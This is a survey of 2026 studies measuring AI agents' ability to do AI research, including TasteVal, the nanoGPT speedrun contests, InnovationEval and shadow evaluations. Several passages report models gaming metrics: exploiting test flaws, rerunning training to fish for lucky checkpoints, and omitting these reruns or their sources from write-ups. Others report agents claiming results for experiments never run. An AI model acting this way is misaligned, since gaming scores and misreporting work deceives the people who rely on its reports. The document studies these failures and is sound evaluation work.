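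ARC-AGI-3 is stronger evidence of transfer. Zeng and colleagues showed that models could already work out the public games once they had a better procedure, and later models did nearly as well on games that the developers had not seen. The models had to discover each game's rules while playing. However, they may have practised working out the rules of small games in general. If so, this is near transfer, from many games to another game, and is weaker evidence about how they would do in a laboratory experiment.

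Calling a task either new or familiar may also be too simple. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes a method, published in *Nature* in April, that scores tasks on 18 kinds of demand, including reasoning, attention and how unusual the task is. Researchers run a model on many scored tasks to profile the demands it can meet, then use that profile to predict whether it will succeed at a task it has never attempted. A model might, for instance, manage hard reasoning in a familiar format but fail at easier reasoning in a strange one. The study found that researchers who disagreed about whether AI can reason had often used tests of very different difficulty.

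If success depends mainly on broad training, developers can extend it to many kinds of research by building more exercises, as Falck and colleagues did for replication. Profiles of this kind could help them find the gaps. But someone has to know roughly what a task looks like before writing an exercise for it or scoring its demands, and nobody knows that about a field that doesn't exist yet. For the highest level of research, a model's skills would have to carry over to tasks very different from its exercises. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize Foundation plans to launch a successor test in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not just the application of known ones.

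## Research tests scored by a fixed measure

In some tests, an AI agent tries to improve on existing methods in AI research. The designers set a problem, such as training a small language model in fewer steps, and write a program that scores each solution. The agent runs experiments for hours or days to raise its score. It may do this by inventing a method, or by tuning or combining methods that people have already invented.

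### Choosing experiments without writing the code

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of research taste, the ability to design experiments and interpret the results, separately from coding skill. An agent with good ideas can still fail at research because its code has bugs, so the model under test describes each experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The model then plans its next experiment. An automated monitor checks that the descriptions leave no research decisions to the coding agent.

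TasteVal has eight tasks, on subjects such as selecting training text and making models resist hostile prompts. The tasks are secret, to prevent contamination, but Jaffe and Sherburn published one they had decided not to use. In it, the researcher has to select the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, and every language counts equally towards the score. An equal share would be about 55 million tokens per language, but the pool has only about 12 million tokens of Zulu. The researcher has to decide whether to repeat the Zulu text four or five times or give Zulu a smaller share and risk a poor score in it.

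Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful Nvidia graphics processor, within an overall limit of 120 hours. Twenty models made six attempts at each task. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid the experts to read about their subject for 4 to 16 hours, then gave them the same coding agent and budgets. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best expert attempt at each task became the baseline.

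Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a compute multiplier of 2.3, meaning it needed less than half as much experimental computing as the expert baseline to reach the same score. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The multiplier compares a model's typical attempt with the best of about three experts, which is a demanding standard. Its 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied greatly between tasks and there were only eight. Opus 5.5 refused one, so its figure is based on seven.

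### How to calculate a compute multiplier

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so the calculation uses the lower of the two final scores:

compute multiplier = expert's hours of computing ÷ model's hours of computing

Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours. A model that reaches 1 after 20 hours and then keeps improving has a multiplier of 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If a weaker model ends with 0.6 after 40 hours, and the expert reached 0.6 after 4 hours, the model's multiplier is 4 ÷ 40 = 0.1.

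Jaffe and Sherburn average results across attempts and tasks using a geometric mean, so a result four times as efficient and one a quarter as efficient cancel out. Multipliers of 4 and 0.25 average √(4 × 0.25) = 1, whereas their ordinary average is about 2.1.

This calculation gives no extra credit for beating the expert's final score. It also cannot rank models too weak to match the expert's first submission. To avoid both problems, each model is compared with GPT-4, Claude Opus 5.0 or the experts, whichever is closest to it in release date. If a new model were twice as efficient as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 were 1.1 times as efficient as the experts, the new model's multiplier would be 2.2.

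The experiments run one after another on a single processor, so a multiplier of 2 means finishing in half the time on the same hardware. It does not mean a laboratory could finish in the same time with half the hardware. A longer series of experiments gives a researcher more chances to learn from the results, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments at once.

### Why efficiency sped up but final scores did not

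Between 2023 and December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every 3 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5 months). Jaffe and Sherburn also scored the quality of the final solutions on a scale where a weak starting solution is 0 and the expert baseline is 1. These scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant change of pace.

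Diminishing returns can explain much of the difference. Suppose an expert's score rises by 0.1 each time the hours double, from 0.8 after 10 hours to 0.9 after 20 and 1 after 40. A model that stays 0.1 ahead of the expert reaches 1 after 20 hours, half the expert's time, so its multiplier is 2, and it finishes at 1.1. A model that stays 0.2 ahead reaches 1 after 10 hours, so its multiplier is 4, but its final score of 1.2 is only 9% higher than the first model's.

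In this example, the multiplier doubles with every 0.1 gain in the final score. If final scores double every 14.6 months, they take about 8.5 months to rise from 0.2 to 0.3 but only 2 months to rise from 1 to 1.1. The multiplier would therefore double faster and faster even though the doubling time for final scores stayed the same. Real progress curves are less regular, so this arithmetic may not account for all of the acceleration.

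The multiplier measures how much experimental computing a laboratory could save on work an expert can already do. The final score measures how far a model gets when it uses the whole budget, and it shows no sudden change in December 2025.

### Optimisation or research taste

TasteVal arguably measures optimisation rather than taste. Each task has a reliable score that usually takes less than ten minutes to compute, so a model can make a small change, check whether the score rises and repeat. Jaffe and Sherburn accept much of this criticism. They report that the best submissions used no novel ideas, and that models have mainly improved at tuning settings and at moderately difficult adaptations of known techniques. They warn that progress may slow if further gains depend on new ideas.

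The researchers also hid the score on four tasks to test how much the models relied on it. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057, but with only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant. Both models sensibly built their own tests, but Opus 4.5 mostly made them from its training data, and these often predicted the real score poorly. Choosing a good measure of progress is part of research taste, and most research tests of this kind give the agent that measure.

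Claude Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much scores varied by chance between runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that.

Yet models have also improved at predicting the results of experiments, which is hard to dismiss as trial and error. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61, and chance variation makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models have closed half of the gap between those two errors. A researcher who can predict an experiment's result does not have to use computing time to run it.

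This is evidence that one part of research taste improves along with other abilities, as the research hypothesis predicts. Jaffe and Sherburn think companies may not yet be training for it directly. But the models they compared differ in size and text-prediction training as well as reinforcement learning, so we cannot tell from the trend how much of the improvement came from practice.

### A contest to train a model in fewer steps

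The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest, started by the researcher Keller Jordan, to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. In one version, contestants have to reach a set level of prediction error in the fewest training steps. They can change the optimiser, which is the rule for adjusting the model's weights after each batch of text, and related settings such as the size of the adjustments, but not the model or the text. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that developers have used the contest's Muon optimiser in much larger models, including Kimi K2.

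Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the company had two agents, one running GPT-5.5 and the other Claude Opus 4.7, work on the contest for two weeks in May. Both could read other contestants' public submissions. They made about 10,000 training runs, and Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. Many of its gains came from combining optimisers that people had recently posted. Opus had stopped working before it found one of the most useful optimisers, and it found that one only because the organisers restarted it and it then checked for new submissions.

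For a second contest that summer, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs by 18 models, this time without internet access. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. The human record had by then fallen to 2,600, so the share of the human gain that an agent achieved is

(3,290 − agent's steps) ÷ (3,290 − 2,600)

Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, which gives 564 ÷ 690, or 81.7%.

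| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days taken | Share of human gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8.1% |

A recipe counted as a record only if it passed eight training runs with random starting points that the agent could not choose. The ranking of the agents is less certain, because two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, or 8% of the human gain. Prime Intellect also usually continued only the most promising of three runs.

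Almost all the models found similar ideas, but the stronger ones tested them more carefully. Weaker models abandoned a whole approach after one bad result, or blamed the idea when their code had crashed. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments, went back to rejected ideas after the recipe had changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that worked, it began testing pairs of changes that hurt results separately but improved them together. These are signs of taste in running and interpreting experiments, and they help explain why Fable 5 made half of its gain after the first day.

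GPT-5.5's results suggest that agents can owe a lot to other people's ideas. In May, with access to public submissions, it got down to about 2,950 steps, but without them it got down only to 3,234. The comparison is rough, because in May it also worked for much longer, built on the other agent's results and had some help from the organisers.

### Improving many methods instead of one

A single contest may happen to suit the methods a model has learned. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 140 tasks from 12 areas of machine learning, including robotics and weather forecasting. In each task, the agent tries to improve one component, such as the optimiser or the training objective. It is given the full code of at least three human methods, and its own method has to work in at least three settings. Limits on model size prevent the agent from winning just by using a bigger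 network.

The weakest human method scores 0 and the strongest 50. For example, if those methods reach 60% and 80% accuracy and the best possible result is 100%, an agent that reaches 90% scores 75. The task score is the geometric mean across settings, so a method that scores 0 in one setting scores 0 on the task. Few human methods were the best in every setting, which is why the strongest ones averaged 42.6 rather than 50.

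The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 28.1 on its first attempt and 36.0 after up to three tests. It beat the human methods in robotics and optimisation but fell well short of them in most other areas. Some models, especially weaker ones, did better when Lyu and colleagues asked them to tune existing methods rather than create new ones.

In five tasks on training language models, the researchers also let agents decide how to divide their computing between small experiments and large ones. Four of the five agents did worse with that choice, which suggests poor taste in choosing experiments. However, even the newest of these models date from early 2026, when the rise that TasteVal recorded had just begun.

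In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at where agents succeed and fail. They ran seven models three times each on 36 tasks lasting 2 to 12 hours, such as speeding up software for graphics processors. They scored solutions from 0 to 1, where 0 was the score of a deliberately poor starting program.

The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 0.739. It led the weakest by 0.237 on average, but by only 0.122 when Li and colleagues counted each model's best run. The weaker models could often find good solutions but did so less reliably, much like the base models in the experiments on repeated attempts. All seven models scored well at turning a plan into working code, from 0.880 to 0.967. Their scores for finding a strong approach early were lower, from 0.473 to 0.612.

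The study also tested whether agents could use experience from one task on another. This experience raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average by 0.093 but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.017. Past results sometimes gave an agent a good idea and sometimes kept it working on a poor one, much as the smothered mate kept the chess players on a worse solution.

### Automated alignment researchers

Two studies from Anthropic's alignment team applied agents to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose the problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one can label the examples. It stands in for the problem people would face in supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method recovers:

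(new method − weak teacher) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and a strong model trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a method that reaches 75% scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best scored 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The agents could try anything, whereas the people were adjusting existing methods, so the comparison doesn't show which group was more inventive. The agents progressed faster when each began with a different research direction. Otherwise they soon converged on a few approaches.

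Some of the methods succeeded in directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. One method, which scored 0.75, picks half of the data to train on. It does this partly by checking whether the weak teacher's label for an example matches its labels for examples that the strong model represents similarly.

The best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, while another worked only on the mathematics data. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance, though they suspect they had not adapted it well. The agents also exploited flaws in the tests. In mathematics, for instance, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so they could label answers without solving the research problem.

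In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in small models. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Every method had to train the model in about 30 minutes without seriously damaging its general abilities. According to Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original models' scores and perfect scores.

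The study compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for at least a year. The researchers had up to eight hours to devise a method and proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only because of random measurement error, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the method's true quality. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' methods did have real effects, since the top one for every problem also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

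Starting from a human idea did not help either. The researchers gave agents a human idea in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. This seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which assigned directions helped. One likely reason is that the later agents all began with a survey of published research, which already gave them plenty of human ideas. In a single trial on flattery, removing the survey cut the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%.

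The later study also came closer to success on a production model. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data that raised the alignment score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, to 65%. The released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

### How the tests judged novelty

A score shows whether a method works but not whether it is new, so the researchers had to judge novelty separately. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and put 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes:

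- Tuned: a known recipe, perhaps with different settings.
- Composed: a new combination of known components, each used much as its inventors had published it.
- Modified: at least one known component with a changed structure.
- Invented: at least one structural component that does not exist in the literature.

None of the 540 was Invented, nor were any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient attempts. More efficient attempts were more often Composed or Modified, and Modified submissions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol. The human experts' submissions were 20% Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified, so the experts invented nothing by this standard either. Forty hours of computing may be too little for invention, or these problems may not need it, so the lack of inventions does not show that models are less original than people.

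The other studies used different judges and standards:

| Study | Who judged novelty | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Language models | 3 of 252 best solutions were new approaches |
| Lyu and colleagues | Human experts | New mechanisms were rare, and agents seldom explained why they should work |
| Prime Intellect | The organisers | No fundamentally new method in 153 runs |
| Chen and colleagues | A language model | Human ideas scored 36 and 41 on two problems, and the agents' winning methods 39 and 42 |

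These judgements can be wrong, because a judge can miss an obscure paper that already describes the method, or mistake a new method for an older one it merely resembles. The ratings also depend on the standards used. Under the scheme that Jaffe and Sherburn used, Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon would probably be rated Composed, even though it was a landmark in AI.

A more novel method is also not necessarily better. Chen and colleagues restricted two agents to ideas that a language model rated as sufficiently novel, and the novelty scores of the agents' winning methods rose to 64 and 66. In a broader check of behaviour, one of these methods did much better than the usual approach and the other did worse.

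*fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes one possible exception to the general lack of invention. In a similar race to train an image classifier, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made mostly marginal changes, while Claude Fable added innovations to a leading solution. However, an innovation in a contest entry may already be known from research elsewhere, and the model may have read about it in training.

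These scores can therefore provide evidence about the first three levels of research work: executing known methods, combining them, and inventing new ones. So far, agents have done the first two as well as experts on some tasks, but only a few results might count as inventing a method. The scores cannot show whether an agent can choose a problem or open a field, because the test designers supply both the problem and the measure of success.

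The most direct attempt to test invention was one stage of Prime Intellect's May contest, in which every idea had to pass a novelty check before the agents could pursue it. Neither agent improved on the starting recipe. This is evidence against the idea that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 can do original research, but no people worked under the same rule, and the company has not reported repeating the test with the much stronger models that came later.

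## Tests of whole research projects

Turning a question into a finding that other people will accept takes many decisions about which idea to pursue, what evidence would settle the question and when to give up. In 2026 several groups gave agents whole projects of this kind, from the first idea to the finished write-up. In the two most careful studies, people still chose the question, so these studies test invention on a set problem, execution, and the research taste needed after the problem is chosen.

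### Rediscovering a human method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether a model can match a recent human innovation that it has never read about. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first trial, which used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method for training language models after they have learned to predict text. In SDPO, the model acts as its own teacher. It rereads a failed attempt alongside feedback, such as an error message, and training moves its original prediction for each token towards the prediction it makes with the feedback in view.

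Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper. Epoch AI gave each a strong existing training method as a baseline and asked for a new technique that scored better. The agents had to think of ideas, write the code, run experiments, interpret the results and repeat until they succeeded or gave up. They had no internet access, but each could use 3,000 hours of GPU time. TasteVal, in which Jaffe and Sherburn found a model more efficient than experts at designing experiments, allowed only 40 hours per attempt. A shortage of computing is therefore less likely to explain a lack of invention here.

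As in the second nanoGPT contest, the result is the share of the human gain that an agent achieved. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the scores after similar amounts of elapsed time and counted only improvements within the task's scope, the share fell to 15%. To see how speed can affect the share, suppose the baseline scores 50 and SDPO reaches 60 in ten hours. A slower method that reaches 53.5 after 20 hours appears to achieve 35% of the gain. If it reached only 51.5 after ten hours, its share in equal time would be 15%.

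Even Sol's small improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5 did worse. Its share was 2%, according to the full report (Owen, 2026), and Owen and Bye count this as no real improvement.

Both models also inflated their results. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's true average. The strongest experts in TasteVal measured this variation to avoid being misled by it, but these models used it to raise their scores. Their transcripts show they recognised that the gains would be false, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened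 to score well.

Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the new mechanisms at length, although the mechanisms did little. Both also barely acknowledged the earlier work behind the mechanisms. Owen and Bye could not tell whether the models were cheating, confused or incoherent. In each case, a person has to check all of the work, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

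### When the models already knew the method

Before Epoch AI finished its analysis, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Both models were probably trained on the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorised its details. Their results therefore show how well a model carries out a method it already knows, and can't show whether either model could have invented it.

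GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by working from a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its account, although it had searched for the name in the code it was given. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. It then presented a different change as its main contribution, though that change added little to its score. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the original paper. None of these attempts matched the paper's result.

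Execution therefore also limited the models' scores. A model that had thought of SDPO on its own might still have scored well below the human researchers, so the 15% and 2% figures may understate how close the models' ideas came. They are also evidence against the view that models execute known methods flawlessly but cannot invent.

Execution and taste are hard to separate here, however, because anyone rebuilding a published method has to decide whether a bad result comes from a wrong idea or from faulty code. Fable 5.1 gave up on an idea that people had already shown to work. Weaker agents in the nanoGPT contest made the same kind of mistake when they blamed an idea for a crash in their code.

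### Unpublished questions, graded by their authors

InnovationEval still gave the agents a number to improve, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues did not in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent cannot have memorised the findings or looked them up, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

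The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The question in the first, on personas, was whether changes to a language model's weights could separate, measure and control its character traits. The task in the second was to build a warning system for TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. The system had to raise an alarm when new data made the predictions less accurate, but ignore harmless changes in the data.

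Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, including a one-day extension. It ran in OpenClaw, a general-purpose program for operating agents, with $3,000 of model use, separate credit for graphics processors, and access to the web. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper. People stepped in three times: to fix a bug in OpenClaw, to grant the extension, and to ask for a more readable rewrite. The authors of the original papers then gave these scores:

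| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6, reject | 1/6, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The personas paper received its highest mark for originality. The reviewers objected mainly to how the agents chose data and drew conclusions. In the TabPFN project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent's alternative detector beat two published ones on artificial changes to the data. On real changes, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and the agent did not test the two published detectors on them.

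Other parts of the work impressed the graders. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Their early hypotheses resembled those the human authors had started with. The personas agent also found that training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not make its behaviour broadly harmful, a minor result that interested its reviewer.

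Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators for predictions. The collaborators' median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30%. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix, but this did not happen.

### Imagination, persistence and following instructions

Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures: poor judgement about what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to problems in the research design, failure to back out of dead ends, poor awareness of time and money, and drift from instructions. These failures have different implications for whether practice can produce research ability, because a model that cannot think of another idea lacks something central to research, while one that forgets its deadline may only need a better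 reminder.

The agents' lack of imagination was clearest after their early ideas failed. Their own reviewers kept pointing out basic weaknesses and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, rather than reframing the question or designing a stronger test. David Africa, who co-wrote the personas paper, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

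The agents' apparent lack of imagination may have come partly from poor judgement about evidence, which is a failure of research taste. They started with their most ambitious hypotheses, tested them on small artificial or hand-picked datasets, and rejected them too soon. An agent that discards its best ideas for bad reasons will be left with dull ones, even if it is good at having ideas. Some of the co-authors blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into an early view of the problem, as the chess players did when they saw the smothered mate.

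The agents also gave up on whole lines of work without starting new ones. Within 14 hours, the TabPFN agent had considered and rejected six approaches. It never tried another, though it had about 110 hours left. It could have started a fresh copy of itself with no record of the failed attempts, but it rarely used copies this way. The task may be partly to blame, because it required a paper and did not allow the agent to report that it had no worthwhile answer.

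Other failures had little to do with ideas. The personas agent planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five. It used just over a third of its budget for model use, and the TabPFN agent used about 40%. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models misjudge time because they learned from records of human work, in which reading and revising a paper takes days. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The main text of the personas paper had no figures, while the human version had 15.

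Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's program for running its models as agents, and this time forced the agent to persist. Whenever it stopped early, a loop checked whether time and money remained and sent it back to work with a new review. Sol made the opposite mistake with its budget. It spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its chosen solution properly. It improved on the earlier attempt by finding a dataset with real changes in it, but it still made no new contribution. Persistence alone was therefore not enough, but because the budget was mismanaged both times, nobody has yet seen what these models do when they use all their resources sensibly.

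Sol also behaved more honestly in this project, where it had to write a defensible paper, than in InnovationEval, where it had a score to raise and searched for lucky runs. This time it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. The difference suggests that a fixed measure can itself encourage bad research habits. The Claude agents also abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to game the evaluation.

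The AI reviews made many of the same criticisms as the human experts, but buried the most serious ones among minor complaints. Both papers deserved rejection, so the trial cannot show whether the AI reviewers recognise good research or would reject almost anything. If a program could judge research reliably, developers could use its judgments as rewards and let models practise on whole projects.

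### Submitting AI-written papers for review

Several developers have tested their systems by submitting AI-written papers to reviewers who did not know who wrote them. Kirgis and colleagues describe two successes. Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for a workshop at ICLR 2025, another major machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Intology's Zochi produced a paper that ACL, a leading conference on language technology, accepted for its main programme in 2025. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

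These acceptances are weaker evidence of research ability than they may seem, because conference decisions depend heavily on chance. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The second share is larger because it counts only accepted papers. If each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and they agree on only 12 or 13 of them, each rejects about half of the other's choices, and they disagree on about 25 papers in all.

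Developers may also report only their successes. A developer that submits 20 papers, each with an independent 10% chance of acceptance, has about an 88% chance of at least one acceptance, by the same calculation as pass@*k*. Readers can therefore learn little about a system from a single accepted paper unless the developer discloses how many others it submitted.

Reviewers can miss serious problems if they read only the paper. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on research projects in 13 areas of computer science. Each agent chose and carried out its own projects, with three attempts per area, producing 117 papers in total. An AI reviewer scored the papers from 0 to 10 using only the text. Three reviewing agents then scored them again with access to the code and experiment records, and the researchers checked every paper themselves.

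| Agent | Score from the text | Score with code and records | Paper did not match the records | Too little evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 26% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 41% |
| Kimi Code with K2.5 | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 82% |

A reviewer that read only the text rated Claude Code's papers about as good as human submissions to ICLR. But this reviewer was poor at distinguishing accepted human papers from rejected ones. It gave them average scores of 5.59 and 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points, while human reviewers had scored the same two groups 1.52 points apart. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

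The agents scored lowest on experimental rigour. Some compared their methods only with old ones, tested on a single small dataset, or reported results for experiments they had never run. More powerful processors did not raise Codex's scores. These are mostly failures of execution and experimental taste, and the study provides less evidence about imagination. The human check deliberately left out novelty because experts may disagree about it, whereas reported numbers can be checked against the records.

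### Four autonomous attempts

In January 2026, Trehan and Chopra published *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, an account of both their failures and their success. In their system, six agents running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated ideas, planned experiments and evaluated results, while Claude Code wrote and ran the programs. The agents developed ideas by combining pairs of published papers. People then chose four to pursue, after asking the source papers' authors about the ideas' quality and feasibility.

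Three of the four projects failed. One was about teaching agents to coordinate with unfamiliar partners, and two were about world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action. One of the world-model projects was meant to combine an existing model with a search method that could be trained along with it. The coding agent ran into time limits after completing only 1% of the training steps, and it replaced the design with a simpler, standard one that no longer tested the idea.

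Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift, and it affected all three failed projects. The agents also kept returning to popular software and data formats from their training, even when their instructions specified something else. This habit resembles routine expertise. In longer sessions, the agents lost track of earlier settings and decisions, and they sometimes announced success when an experiment had plainly failed.

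The fourth project examined a way to detect jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. The method checks whether a model's repeated answers to a prompt differ in meaning, and the paper showed why the method can fail on models with stronger safety training. Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including this paper. The human reviewer and two of the three AI reviewers rated it a borderline acceptance, and the third rated it a strong acceptance.

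The human reviewer found the paper's originality mainly in showing the limits of a borrowed method, which is a real contribution but a smaller one than a working alternative. Such a result may also be more easily accepted by AI reviewers, since Zhang and colleagues found that they gave credit for honest negative results where human reviewers would not. People had also stopped most of the failed experiments and made the final edits to the paper, so even the successful project was not fully autonomous.

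### How much these tests can establish

Both main studies are very small. InnovationEval compared its agents with only one method, SDPO, and a different one might have been easier or harder to rediscover. SDPO was also chosen after people knew that it worked. Many human projects fail, and Epoch AI did not ask other researchers to attempt the task with the same budget. The shadow evaluations used two papers, whose authors had worked for months with far more computing power than the agents received. The agents fell short of these papers, so they did not match successful research teams, but the results do not show how they compare with an ordinary researcher given a week.

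*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) is a larger study with similar results, but it measures how closely agents' decisions match those of human researchers. It compares 456 research attempts by agents with the decisions behind 152 papers that ICLR had selected for talks. Given similar background, the agents often failed to make the key decisions that the humans had made. However, an agent could make different decisions and still do good research, so a low similarity score doesn't necessarily mean poor taste.

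The graders in the shadow evaluations knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. AI reviewers made similar criticisms, so bias is unlikely to explain the rejections. But it could have affected the exact scores and the list of failures, which depends on how people read the agents' records. Some members of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say that other bottlenecks may remain even if agents overcome these failures, and they want people who disagree with them to help run future trials.

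The programs around the models may have hidden some of their ability. The bug in OpenClaw forced the TabPFN agent to restart 14 times and the personas agent five times, and each restart erased some of the agent's working memory. Two-thirds of the collaborators thought such limitations might explain a failure. But the two papers were similarly poor despite the different numbers of restarts, and the run in Codex had most of the same problems. Kirgis and colleagues had also asked Fable 5 to improve their set-up after some practice runs, but its sweeping changes, based on a single example, did not solve the main problems.

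Fable 5's 2% in InnovationEval may partly reflect a restriction that Anthropic imposed. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research, so the researchers left it out of their main trials. Fable 5 could still do some useful work in the area, since it came closest to the human record in Prime Intellect's second nanoGPT contest.

Models have also improved since these trials. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that by late October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. Epoch AI had also tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet automate that work. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.,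 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were not only improving but also becoming harder to measure.

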